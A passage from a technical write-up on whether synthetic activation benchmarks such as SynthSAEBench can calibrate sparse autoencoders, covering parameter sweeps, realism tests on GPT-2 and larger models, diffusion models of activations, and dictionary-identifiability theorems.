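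They followed up on two of these in *Minor sparse coding update* (2023), planting eight features per dimension instead of two and making firing rates decay as a power law instead of exponentially. They also switched to a much smaller transformer, with 16 residual dimensions instead of 256. The two sets of plots then looked much more alike, and they tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features. However, they had changed the generator and the real model at the same time, and they suspected that insufficient training of the SAEs had caused the original mismatch. The closer match is therefore weak evidence for the new settings.

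Their original report also inferred, from the absence of dead latents, that the larger transformer might have more than 100,000 features. One author later regretted publishing this figure because readers took it too seriously despite its many caveats. The episode illustrates a general risk of indirect inference, which will attribute any difference in training between the two kinds of data to the features.

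Indirect inference also fails if different values of $\theta$ give the same results. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, for example, one-dimensional features with $\alpha=0.3$ give a loss proportional to $L^{-0.3}$, and so do manifolds with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.3$. If the SAE grows from a thousand to a million latents, the number of features it finds increases a thousandfold in the first case but only about 270-fold in the second. An experimenter who compared only the slopes of the loss curves could not tell the two cases apart.

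Firing rates add information but are hard to interpret. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by firing rate and fitted power laws between ranks 100 and 10,000. The slope was −0.74 for the SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one with 32,000. They write that $\alpha$ would lie between 0.5 and 0.7 if latents matched features one to one. But they define the slope as $-(1+\alpha)$, which makes $\alpha$ negative, about −0.26 and −0.43. With a negative $\alpha$, tiling would not dominate. The rates that SynthSAEBench specifies have a slope of about −0.72 over the same ranks, assuming that the sampler stretches its power law linearly. Nobody fitted this slope to the SAEs, but it is very close to that of the narrower one, though not to that of the wider one.

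The number of dead latents is informative only for some SAE designs. On SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit SAEs never had any, while BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs had more at low L0. Many of these latents still fired occasionally, so the count depends on how long the experimenter waits before declaring a latent dead. The count also depends on the activations' mean offset, so the experimenter should match that offset first.

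The errors of an SAE offer further results to match. Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that a linear function of the activation predicts 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared norm, and that large SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that a linear function cannot predict stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew. They explain these patterns by adding a dense component to the sparse linear model:

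$$\mathbf{a}=\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{d}_i+\text{Dense}(\mathbf{a}),$$

where the last term could be noise or nonlinear features. SynthSAEBench has no such term. If its SAE errors failed to show the same patterns, changing the number or overlap of its features might not help, because the formula itself would be incomplete.

### Varying the unknowns

Instead of estimating an unknown, researchers can vary it over a wide range and check whether the conclusions change. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this for several settings of SynthSAEBench, one at a time. They set the SAEs' L0 to 25, except in the firing-rate sweep, where they reduced it along with the rates.

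| Setting | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 256 to 1,536, or a mean maximum cosine of about 0.26 down to 0.11 | With more overlap, explained variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit |
| Scale of the random correlations | 0 to 0.25 | With stronger correlations, explained variance mostly rose, F1 fell slightly and MCC showed no clear trend |
| Number of shared factors behind the correlations | 1 to 100 | Almost no effect |
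| Firing rates | All reduced by the same factor | The same designs led |
| Spread of feature strengths | 0.5 to 10 | With more spread, MCC rose while F1 and explained variance fell; L1 SAEs had the best MCC at high spread |
| Hierarchy | Two children per parent and six levels below the root, instead of four and three | The same designs led |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the overall pattern is stable, with Matryoshka SAEs best on MCC and F1 and Matching Pursuit SAEs best on reconstruction. The exception is that the L1 SAE, the oldest design, leads on MCC at high spread, and they do not know why. It did poorly on every measure in the sweep with the deeper hierarchy.

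How much this exception matters depends on whether the strengths of real features vary this much. With a spread of 10 around mean strengths of 4 to 5, the generator replaces negative draws with zero, and the positive strengths have a standard deviation of about 0.7 times their mean. An exponential distribution is more variable, with a ratio of 1, and a generator with exponential strengths can also match the norm statistics of Pythia-160m. The setting where L1 SAEs lead is therefore not obviously unrealistic, and a claim that Matryoshka SAEs recover directions best should include the spread for which it holds.

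The zeros also distort the F1 scores in this sweep. At a spread of 10, about a third of the draws are negative and become zero, so about a third of all firings add nothing to the activation. The published definition of F1 still counts them as firings. If the code follows that definition, no SAE could detect much more than two thirds of a typical feature's firings without false positives, and part of the drop in F1 comes from the scoring.

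The correlation sweep covers a narrower range of correlations than its range of scales suggests. Whenever any feature's squared factors add up to more than 0.99, the sampler shrinks all factors until no feature exceeds that limit. With 25 factors and 16,384 features, this should begin at a scale of about 0.125, so correlations should barely change over the upper half of the range. The typical correlation between two features would then be at most about 0.08, whereas the earlier pair that fires together on 3% of samples needs 0.46. The sweep therefore provides little evidence about strongly associated features outside the hierarchy.

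Changing one setting at a time can also miss combinations that reverse a ranking. For example, L1 SAEs might lead at a much lower spread if overlap were also lower, and only a sweep over both settings would show this. None of the sweeps varies the number of features, which had a large effect in Choi and colleagues' work.

None of them varies which features lie close together, either. An experimenter could test the effect of this by planting a real SAE's latents, with their directions, firing rates and co-occurrences, in two versions of the synthetic data. Each latent would keep its own direction in the first version, and the directions would be shuffled among the latents in the second. Both versions would have the same number of features, overall overlap and firing statistics. The covariance would differ, because it depends on whether features that fire together also overlap, so the experimenter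 would have to report each version's spectrum alongside its scores.

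## Testing whether synthetic samples behave like real activations

To test whether a generator's samples behave like real activations, an experimenter has to compare the two on statistics that were not used to fit the generator. For example, the colouring transform gives samples from any planted dictionary the real mean and covariance, so a matching covariance is no evidence for that dictionary.

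The easiest test is to compare a few held-out statistics of the real and synthetic samples. A harder test is to train a classifier to tell the two apart, since it can detect differences that nobody thought to measure. The hardest of the three is to insert the synthetic samples into the language model, because they pass only if the later layers respond to them as they do to real activations.

### Held-out statistics

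The real activations for this check should come from texts that the experimenter did not use to fit the generator. Two sets of real activations differ slightly by chance, and that difference is the best score we can expect from a generator.

Some statistics look independent of the fit but aren't. To measure how heavy-tailed activations are, an experimenter might take the fourth power of their component along a random direction $\mathbf u$. Averaged over all directions, this is

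$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf u}(\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf a)^4=\frac{3\,\|\mathbf a\|^4}{D(D+2)},$$

which depends only on the norm. A generator fitted to the distribution of norms passes automatically. Fourth powers along particular directions, such as the leading eigenvectors of the covariance, do not follow from the norms and make a better test.

Another suitable statistic is how well a linear function of an activation predicts its squared norm. Engels and colleagues found that the prediction is almost perfect on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It is exact for perpendicular features that fire at fixed strengths $s_i$, because each active feature adds $s_i^2$ to the inner product of the activation with $\sum_i s_i\mathbf d_i$. It can fail badly when there are more features than dimensions. If $N$ features in random directions in $D$ dimensions fire independently, equally often and equally strongly, a linear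 function explains only about $D/N$ of the variance in the squared norm, or 5% for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Features in SynthSAEBench fire at uneven rates and their firings are correlated, which should raise this figure, but fitting the norm's mean and standard deviation does not ensure that the figure reaches the value for real activations.

A large mean offset can also make the norm predictable, without any features. For a Gaussian with mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the share of variance that a linear function explains is

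$$R^2=\frac{4\,\boldsymbol\mu^\top\Sigma\boldsymbol\mu}{4\,\boldsymbol\mu^\top\Sigma\boldsymbol\mu+2\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma^2}.$$

An experimenter should first compute this value from the real mean and covariance. If it is close to 1, the statistic tests little beyond what the fit already determined.

### Training a classifier

In a classifier test, the experimenter trains a classifier to distinguish real activations from synthetic ones and scores it on held-out examples of both. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random real activation as more likely to be real than a random synthetic one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

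With equal numbers of real and synthetic vectors, the best accuracy any classifier can reach is $\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV})$, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of vectors. Chance-level accuracy is therefore good evidence of a close match if the classifier is powerful and was trained on plenty of data, but not if it is weak. Linear classifiers mostly exploit differences in the mean, and quadratic ones also use differences in covariance. A coloured generator matches the mean and covariance by construction, so the test needs a more flexible classifier, such as a small neural network.

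But a flexible classifier may tell real samples from synthetic ones for trivial reasons. Language models often compute in 16-bit precision, which restricts each coordinate to a coarse grid of values, while a generator working in 32-bit precision produces values between those grid points. Rounding both kinds of sample in the same way can remove this difference. Duplicates cause a similar problem because texts that begin with the same words have identical activations at those words, which a classifier can memorise.

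If the classifier succeeds for a more interesting reason, the experimenter can find the responsible statistic and add it to the fit, but the next check then needs new statistics. The AUROC doesn't measure whether a difference affects the language model.

### Perturbing GPT-2

Researchers can test whether synthetic samples behave like real activations by inserting them into the model and checking for two regularities found in earlier experiments on GPT-2. First, a small change to a real activation in an early layer has little effect on the last layer until the change reaches a certain size, and then the effect grows abruptly. Researchers call the region of little effect an *activation plateau*. Second, the abrupt growth comes sooner when the change points towards another real activation than when it points towards a random one.

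Error correction could explain these plateaus, because a network that computes with features in superposition has to suppress small amounts of interference. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that stable regions emerge during training and become more sharply defined with more training or a larger model.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, used both regularities to test synthetic activations. They ran GPT-2 small on ten-token prompts and perturbed the last token's activation $A$ at layer 1 in 100 steps,

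$$A(n)=A+0.5\,n\,D,$$

where $D$ is the unit vector from $A$ towards a target activation. At each step, they measured how far the activation after layer 11, the last layer, had moved. They recorded the step at which this distance rose most steeply.

They compared four kinds of target, with 1,000 perturbations each:

- real activations from other prompts;
- random draws from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of 32,000 real activations;
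- sums of SAE latents matched on sparsity, made by replacing each latent active on $A$ with one that fires about equally often, at the same strength;
- sums of SAE latents matched on cosines as well, in which each weaker latent has the same cosine with the strongest latent as its counterpart on $A$.

Each synthetic kind was compared with the real targets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A value of 0.45 means that, at some step, the share of runs whose steepest rise has already occurred differs by 45 percentage points between the two kinds. Two sets of 1,000 draws from the same distribution would have a KS statistic above 0.06 only 5% of the time.

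| Target | Average step of steepest rise | KS distance from real, fixed steps | KS distance from real, relative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian with real mean and covariance | 52 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Latents matched on sparsity | 50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Latents matched on sparsity and cosines | 43 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Latents chosen at random | 51 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Matched on sparsity and cosines, but not placed near $A$ | 50 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

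On the fixed-step test, each added constraint brought the samples closer to real activations. The Gaussian did worst, although its norms, means and covariances matched those of real activations on average.

Part of the improvement came from distance, though. The recipe for the fourth kind also set the cosine between its strongest latent and the strongest latent on $A$ to about 0.42, which is the average cosine between two real activations. This put the targets closer to $A$, which tends to produce an earlier rise. Giglemiani and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with relative steps, each covering 1% of the way to the target. The advantage of matching cosines shrank to 0.22 against 0.27, and latents chosen at random did slightly better than both. The order among the latent-based samples is somewhat uncertain, since the sparsity-matched samples scored 0.28 in one fixed-step run and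 0.31 in another. The Gaussian was clearly the worst with both fixed and relative steps.

The second test started from synthetic activations and perturbed them towards random ones. Giglemiani and colleagues recorded the step at which the last layer's activation had moved by 20 units. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. The latents matched on cosines did about as well as the Gaussian samples, and those matched only on sparsity did worse. An experimenter who had run only the first test, where the cosine-matched latents succeeded, would have wrongly concluded that they were nearly realistic.

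SAE reconstructions of real activations did much better on the same tests. As targets, they had a KS distance of only 0.02 with fixed steps and 0.11 with relative steps, and they had plateaus around them. A reconstruction is also a sparse sum of latents, so sparse sums can behave like real activations. The synthetic sums lacked the right combination of latents. Giglemiani and colleagues controlled the latents' cosines with the strongest latent but not the cosines among the weaker ones, and they left co-occurrence to future work.

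Measurements of well-reconstructed GPT-2 activations suggest that a generator should also match how unevenly the active latents contribute and how much their directions overlap. About 21 latents were active on average. The strongest supplied about 49% of the total and the second strongest about 10%. In SynthSAEBench, 34 features of similar strength are active, so each supplies about 3%. Latents active together in GPT-2 had an average cosine of 0.29, compared with a typical 0.036 between random directions in SynthSAEBench. Some of that overlap may be an SAE error, since an SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features. But it also fits the bag-of-words result that features that fire together share directions.

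### Larger models

The GPT-2 study covered one layer of one small model. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested simpler synthetic activations on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. One kind was again drawn from a Gaussian with the real mean and covariance. They made another by shuffling each coordinate separately among real activations, which keeps each coordinate's distribution but destroys the correlations between coordinates.

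They passed each activation through a layer and divided its norm after the layer by its norm before. Real activations usually grew moderately. The synthetic ones grew less, and at many layers they shrank, which requires the layer's output to point partly opposite to the activation. The first two columns of scores below come from classifying activations by this ratio alone.

| Model | Gaussian, best layer | Gaussian, last layer tested | Gaussian, barrier test |
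|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.555 | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.742 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 | 0.938 |

The values are AUROCs. Guessing would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 for 128 activations of each kind, so the last-layer scores for Llama and Qwen are compatible with guessing. Shuffled activations were usually even easier to recognise, with best-layer scores of 0.99 or more on all three models.

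For the barrier test, Finlayson and colleagues moved from one activation to another along a circle of constant norm and measured how quickly the output of several successive layers changed. Between two real activations, a stretch of rapid change separated two regions of slow change. Two synthetic activations usually lay in the same slow region. This refines the GPT-2 result by showing that a Gaussian sample can have a stable region around it without a boundary separating it from other samples. The speed of change at the activation itself, measured over a single layer, did not distinguish real activations from synthetic ones.

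The layer at which activations are compared also matters. The growth of the synthetic activations approached that of real ones after more layers, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. An experimenter who looks only at the model's final output could therefore miss a difference that was obvious one layer after the insertion.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested directions rather than whole samples. In six models, they rotated early activations towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which each rotation broke the plateau. Let $x$ and $y$ be the components of the perturbation along the two directions at the breaking point, and $x_1$ and $y_1$ the breaking points along each direction alone. They fitted

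$$\left(\frac{x}{x_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{y}{y_1}\right)^p=1 .$$

At $p=2$, the boundary is an ellipse and neither direction is special. A larger $p$ means a mixture has to be larger than either pure perturbation to break the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a $p$ of about 2.3 for directions obtained from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". SAE latents gave smaller values, still above 2, and random directions and principal components gave about 2. The effect is modest, since at $p=2.3$ an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only 4.6% larger than either alone. In a toy model with known features, $p$ exceeded 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the test directions rotated away from them.

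An experimenter could apply the same measurement to a planted dictionary. Random planted directions, like those of SynthSAEBench, should give a value of about 2 even after colouring. Samples built from them would probably fail the other insertion tests, because the later layers learned to respond to the model's own features.

Failing an insertion test would not disqualify a generator as an SAE benchmark. If every real activation were rotated in the same way, the model's later layers could no longer use them, and a classifier could easily tell them from the originals. But an SAE would face essentially the same problem, because all the feature directions would rotate together. Training might differ slightly, since common optimisers treat coordinates separately. Insertion tests are therefore most informative for generators that take their directions from the model. For a generator with random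 directions, it is fairer to compare how SAEs train on its samples and on real activations.

### The same method on two kinds of synthetic data

The study of SAE error by Engels and colleagues shows how much can depend on the synthetic data. They fit a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error. The error the map cannot predict should come mainly from the SAE's mistakes on features it has learned, rather than from features it has missed.

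To test this, they used SAE reconstructions of real activations in place of the activations themselves. Each reconstruction was a known sum of latents that had fired together on real text. They passed these sums through the same SAE again and hid some of the latents to imitate a narrower SAE. They also added noise to the input to imitate a dense component, and to the output to imitate the SAE's errors. Each estimate closely tracked the kind of noise it was meant to measure, as reported earlier, and only weakly tracked the other kind, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.10.

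The second test used sums of random vectors instead. Each sum combined about 100 vectors, drawn with power-law frequencies from a set of 100,000 in 4,000 dimensions. Without noise, the visible features and the linear prediction should together have explained a constant share of the variance however many features were hidden, but the share dipped when an intermediate number were hidden.

A short calculation accounts for the dip. Suppose the visible features carry a share $f$ of the variance, and the hidden ones fire independently of them and spread over the same dimensions in the same proportions. The best linear estimate of the hidden part is then $(1-f)$ times the activation, and the unexplained share is

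$$(1-f)-(1-f)^2=f(1-f).$$

This share is zero when all or none of the features are visible, and a quarter when $f$ is one half. The method would count it as SAE error even though there was none. Colouring would not help, because it transforms the visible and hidden parts in the same way.

Testing with only the random vectors would have led an experimenter to reject the method, even though it passed the test with SAE latents. The method can succeed only if the hidden features lie largely in different dimensions from the visible ones, or fire in ways that the visible ones predict. Sums of SAE latents apparently meet one of these conditions well enough, but the two tests do not show which condition mattered, because they also differed in the number of features and in how the features fired. A test built from SAE latents also assumes that real features resemble latents.

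### A diffusion model of activations

An experimenter can also model the distribution of activations without assuming any features. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators, on a billion residual-stream activations. These came from the middle layers of two Llama models, with one billion and eight billion parameters, and included every token of each text except the special first one.

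Training starts from a real activation $\mathbf z_0$, with each coordinate rescaled to mean zero and variance one, and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\boldsymbol\epsilon$:

$$\mathbf z_t=(1-t)\,\mathbf z_0+t\,\boldsymbol\epsilon,\qquad 0\le t\le 1 .$$

The network receives $\mathbf z_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\boldsymbol\epsilon-\mathbf z_0$, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a sample, it starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the opposite direction. It processes each token separately, as an SAE does. The largest version for the smaller Llama had 3.3 billion parameters, more than the language model.

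Luo and colleagues judged the samples mainly by the Fréchet distance,

$$\mathrm{FD}=\|\boldsymbol\mu_r-\boldsymbol\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $r$ stands for the real activations and $g$ for the generated ones. They used 50,000 of each.

| Compared with real activations | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
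|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Diffusion samples, largest model trained | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

By Fréchet distance, the diffusion samples were closer to real activations than the SAE reconstructions were, even though the reconstructions started from real activations. But this distance compares only means and covariances. A Gaussian fitted to both would score close to 0.22 on the smaller Llama, better than the best diffusion model, and so would any coloured generator. A good score therefore doesn't show that a diffusion model has learned more than a Gaussian, though a bad score can still reveal a bad model. Luo and colleagues also plotted the first two principal components. Samples became hard to tell from real activations on that plot after about 20 denoising steps, but SAE reconstructions look just as convincing there.

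Their insertion test is more demanding. They mixed real activations half and half with noise, used the diffusion model to remove the noise, and put the results back into the larger Llama. This raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. The result shows that the diffusion model can restore details obscured by noise, but it doesn't cover samples generated from pure noise, because half of each input was still the original activation. A sample from pure noise would disrupt the prediction anyway, since it has no connection with the surrounding text, so the fair comparison would be a real activation from another text, as in the GPT-2 study.

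The diffusion model contains no planted features, so an SAE trained on its samples can't be scored on feature recovery. The diffusion model's internal units can't replace planted features, because they were learned in training and nobody knows which features they should match. Luo and colleagues did find that single units detected concepts better than single SAE latents, with an average AUROC of 0.84 against 0.70 on the smaller Llama.

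The diffusion model could still help test a generator that does have planted features. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations. An experimenter could add noise to the generator's samples, measure the model's error in predicting that noise, and compare these losses with those for held-out real activations and samples from a matched Gaussian. The whole distribution of losses should match that of the real activations, because unusually low losses can also indicate unrealistic samples. For example, a vector near the average activation may be easy to denoise even if no real activation lies there.

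Diffusion samples could also serve as a reference in the plateau and barrier tests. If they passed where a matched Gaussian failed, that would show that realistic single-token activations can be generated from scratch, so the test itself could not explain a planted-feature generator's failure. Training SAEs on diffusion samples would show whether a good model of the distribution is enough to reproduce how SAEs train on real activations.

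Luo and colleagues used the diffusion model to repair *steered* activations, to which they had added a direction to change the language model's output. Adding noise and removing it again made the resulting text more fluent at the same strength of steering. Repairing samples from a planted-feature generator this way would make the list of active features unreliable, because the repair could weaken a planted feature, remove it or add something that resembles another one. The experimenter therefore has to train and score the SAE on the uncorrected samples, but can safely use the size of the correction as a measure of realism.

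## What a perfect match would leave undecided

Even if a generator passed all of these tests because its samples had exactly the same distribution as real activations, an experimenter could not conclude that an SAE recovers real features as well as it recovers the planted ones. Different dictionaries can produce identical activations, and the score depends on which one the experimenter planted.

### From matched activations to a recovery score

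The argument for calibration has three steps:

1. An SAE learns only from activations.
2. If synthetic and real activations have the same distribution, an SAE will therefore behave the same way on both.
3. Its recovery score on the synthetic samples therefore estimates how well it recovers the real features.

SAEs learn only from activations, because the training loss uses neither the planted directions nor the later layers of the language model. Most SAEs also process each token separately, so a generator doesn't have to reproduce token order.

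Matched activations give an SAE the same range of possible outcomes as real ones, but not necessarily the same dictionary, since SAEs can learn different dictionaries even from the same source of activations. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents closely matched a latent in the reference after training on 5 million activations, and 29% after 50 million. They prove that the dictionaries eventually agree as the data grow, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions to the training objective share the same directions.

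Any result that doesn't refer to the planted dictionary will carry over to real activations, including explained variance, the share of dead latents and the agreement between training runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to language models. They note that the contrast between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs also appears on language models, and that simple supervised classifiers detect concepts better than SAE latents do on both kinds of data. These parallels are good evidence that SAEs behave similarly on the two kinds of data, but none of them depended on knowing a language model's true features.

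The recovery score does refer to the planted dictionary. Let $\hat{\mathbf D}$ be the dictionary that the SAE learns and $S$ a recovery score such as the MCC. The third step assumes that

$$S(\hat{\mathbf D},\mathbf D_{\text{planted}})=S(\hat{\mathbf D},\mathbf D_{\text{real}}).$$

Matching the activations ensures only that $\hat{\mathbf D}$ is typical of what the SAE would learn on real ones. The equation also requires that the planted dictionary be the one the real model uses. If an SAE gets a perfect score on matched samples, its latents are the planted features, so it recovers the real features exactly as well as the planted dictionary agrees with the real one. The experimenter still doesn't know how well the two dictionaries agree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* similarly notes that nobody can evaluate how well any SAE recovers the true concepts without access to them. It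 therefore studies agreement between training runs, which is necessary but not sufficient for recovering those concepts.

A generator can match real activations perfectly even if its planted features are just a list of stored vectors. An experimenter could store 200 million real activations and make each one a planted feature that fires alone. Every sample would then be a real activation, so no test on single activations could distinguish the samples from real data, and the average L0 would be 1. To exclude this generator, the experimenter has to limit the number of features, and nobody knows the right limit for a language model.

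### Two dictionaries for the same activations

The problem also arises with only two sensible features. Suppose a dictionary, called *separate*, has a parent feature that fires on 20% of tokens and a child feature that fires on 5%, only when the parent does. Both have strength 1, and their directions $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf c$ are at right angles.

A *merged* dictionary can produce the same activations. Its first feature also has direction $\mathbf p$, but fires only on the 15% of tokens where the parent occurs without the child. Its second feature fires on the 5% where both occur, with direction $\mathbf u=(\mathbf p+\mathbf c)/\sqrt2$ and strength $\sqrt2$.

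| Share of tokens | Activation | Active in the separate dictionary | Active in the merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $\mathbf 0$ | nothing | nothing |
| 15% | $\mathbf p$ | parent | parent without child |
| 5% | $\mathbf p+\mathbf c$ | parent and child | merged feature |

The two generators produce identical samples, so no one could tell them apart even with unlimited data. If the parent is "animal" and the child is "dog", the merged dictionary contains "animal other than a dog" and "dog", which are also reasonable concepts. The merged dictionary has an L0 of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the separate dictionary, and a lower average sum of strengths, 0.22 instead of 0.25. Training an SAE to be sparse by either measure will therefore favor the merged dictionary.

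Suppose the experimenter planted the separate dictionary and an SAE learned the merged one. The first latent has a cosine of 1 with the parent, and the second has a cosine of 0.707 with the child, so the MCC is 0.85. The first latent fires on only three quarters of the parent's firings, for an F1 of 0.857. The second fires on all of the child's, so the mean F1 is 0.93. If the experimenter had planted the merged dictionary instead, the same SAE would score 1.0 on both measures.

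| The SAE learns | Separate dictionary planted | Merged dictionary planted |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionary | MCC 1.0, F1 1.0 | MCC 0.85, F1 0.93 |
| Merged dictionary | MCC 0.85, F1 0.93 | MCC 1.0, F1 1.0 |

(The F1 of 0.93 for the merged SAE assumes that the scoring program assigns the second latent to the child. That latent is equally close to the parent, and if the program chose the parent instead, the mean F1 would fall to 0.63.)

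In the earlier example with "animal" and "dog", this outcome was an error, called absorption, because the generator contained separate features. On a real model, the same SAE might have made an error or might have found the features the model uses. Ten unrelated parent-child pairs of this kind would allow $2^{10}$, or 1,024, different dictionaries for the same activations.

The ambiguity is even greater if two features always fire together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without additional assumptions. In the parent-child example, the parent sometimes fires alone, so its direction appears in the data, but no activation points along the child's direction.

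### When varying strengths break the tie

The tie depends on the constant strengths. Suppose that the parent has strength $s$ and the child strength $t$ when both fire. To reproduce that activation, the merged dictionary needs

$$s\,\mathbf p+t\,\mathbf c=(s-t)\,\mathbf p+\sqrt2\,t\,\mathbf u .$$

If $s$ and $t$ vary independently, they will rarely be equal, so both merged features have to be active and the merged dictionary has the same L0 as the separate one. Whenever the child is stronger than the parent, the first coefficient is negative. Most SAEs do not allow negative coefficients, so they could not reconstruct those samples exactly with the merged dictionary.

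Variation that scales both strengths equally does not help an SAE separate parent from child, because $\mathbf p+\mathbf c$ then only gets longer or shorter. SynthSAEBench comes close to this case. It scales each child's strength with its parent's, so their ratio depends only on the child's own draw. For the children of the benchmark's root features, the ratio typically varies by about 14%. A merged direction would miss only about 0.5% of the squared length that such a pair contributes, so keeping the two features apart would barely improve an SAE's reconstruction.

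Even strong independent variation does not fully determine the child's direction. For any positive number $\alpha$,

$$s\,\mathbf p+t\,\mathbf c=(s+\alpha t)\,\mathbf p+t\,(\mathbf c-\alpha\mathbf p).$$

If the child never fires without the parent, $\mathbf c-\alpha\mathbf p$ can replace the child's direction $\mathbf c$ without changing L0 or making any coefficient negative. At $\alpha=1$, the cosine between the two directions is only 0.71. Counting active features therefore cannot rule out these alternatives.

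A penalty on the sum of the strengths excludes them because they make the sum larger. But it also falls as the solution's direction for the child tilts towards the parent's, until some sample would need a negative coefficient. If both strengths vary independently between 0.5 and 1.5, the child is at most three times as strong as the parent, and the exact solution with the lowest penalty has a cosine of 0.95 with the child's true direction. The true direction has the lowest penalty only if the child is sometimes far stronger than the parent or sometimes fires without it.

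### What the uniqueness theorems require

Defenders of calibration can reply that such ties are special cases. Mathematicians have proved, under various sets of conditions, that only one dictionary can explain a set of sparse data, apart from the order and scale of its features. If a generator met one of these sets of conditions and matched the real activations, its planted features would have to agree with those in any equally sparse dictionary for the real model.

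Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, considered the dictionary that reproduces the data exactly with the smallest total strength. They asked whether the planted dictionary is a *local minimum*, which means that no small change to its directions reduces the total. They assumed as many features as dimensions and independent firings with a common probability $p$, with strengths drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero. With enough samples, the planted dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum if

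$$\max_i\sqrt{\sum_{j\ne i}(\mathbf d_i^\top\mathbf d_j)^2}<1-p .$$

The left side measures how much one feature's direction overlaps with all the others combined. The number of samples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Other local minima may still exist, although the experiments in two dimensions found only the planted dictionary.

Superposition rules out this overlap condition. For $N$ directions in $D$ dimensions, the left side is at least $\sqrt{N/D-1}$ however the directions are arranged, so it is at least 1 when there are twice as many features as dimensions. For SynthSAEBench it is at least 4.5. Gribonval and Schnass left open the case of more features than dimensions.

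A newer result has a similar limit. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof by Cui and colleagues that SAEs recover extremely sparse features when no two of their directions have a positive inner product. In $D$ dimensions, at most $2D$ directions can meet this condition, so the limit is 1,536 for SynthSAEBench, which has 768 dimensions.

Independence matters as much as overlap. In the parent-child example, tilting the child's direction slightly towards the parent reduces the parent's coefficient wherever both fire. It adds a small coefficient wherever the child fires alone. For two features at right angles with equal, constant strengths, the necessary condition that Gribonval and Schnass derive therefore requires the child to fire without the parent at least half the time. A child that always fires with its parent fails this test, and so does one that fires with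 its parent 60% of the time. (Their criterion allows negative coefficients, so the threshold would be different for most SAEs.)

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, proved a stronger result for dictionaries with as many features as dimensions. If the features fire independently and rarely enough, with strengths equally likely to be positive or negative, then any other dictionary that fits the data has a feature that fires more often than every planted one. Their proof uses the fact that any alternative feature combines the coefficients of several planted ones. Features that fire independently and rarely seldom fire together, so a combination of two fires more often than either alone.

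Subtracting the child's coefficients from the parent's has the opposite effect, giving a feature that fires on 15% of tokens, fewer than the parent's 20%. This is the first feature of the merged dictionary. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem applies only to features that fire independently.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) allows more features than dimensions. Its result requires that no two different combinations of at most $k$ features give the same activation, and that the data include samples from every possible set of $k$ features, with strengths that vary enough. Under these conditions, any method that reproduces the data exactly with at most $k$ active features per sample must have found the planted dictionary.

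When $k$ is 34, the average number of active features in SynthSAEBench, 35 random samples from every set are enough. But 16,384 features form about $6\times10^{104}$ sets of that size, so the total would exceed $10^{106}$ samples. The recommended training set has 200 million. A smaller total might be enough in practice, but in a hierarchy some of these sets can never occur, such as those that contain "dog" without "animal".

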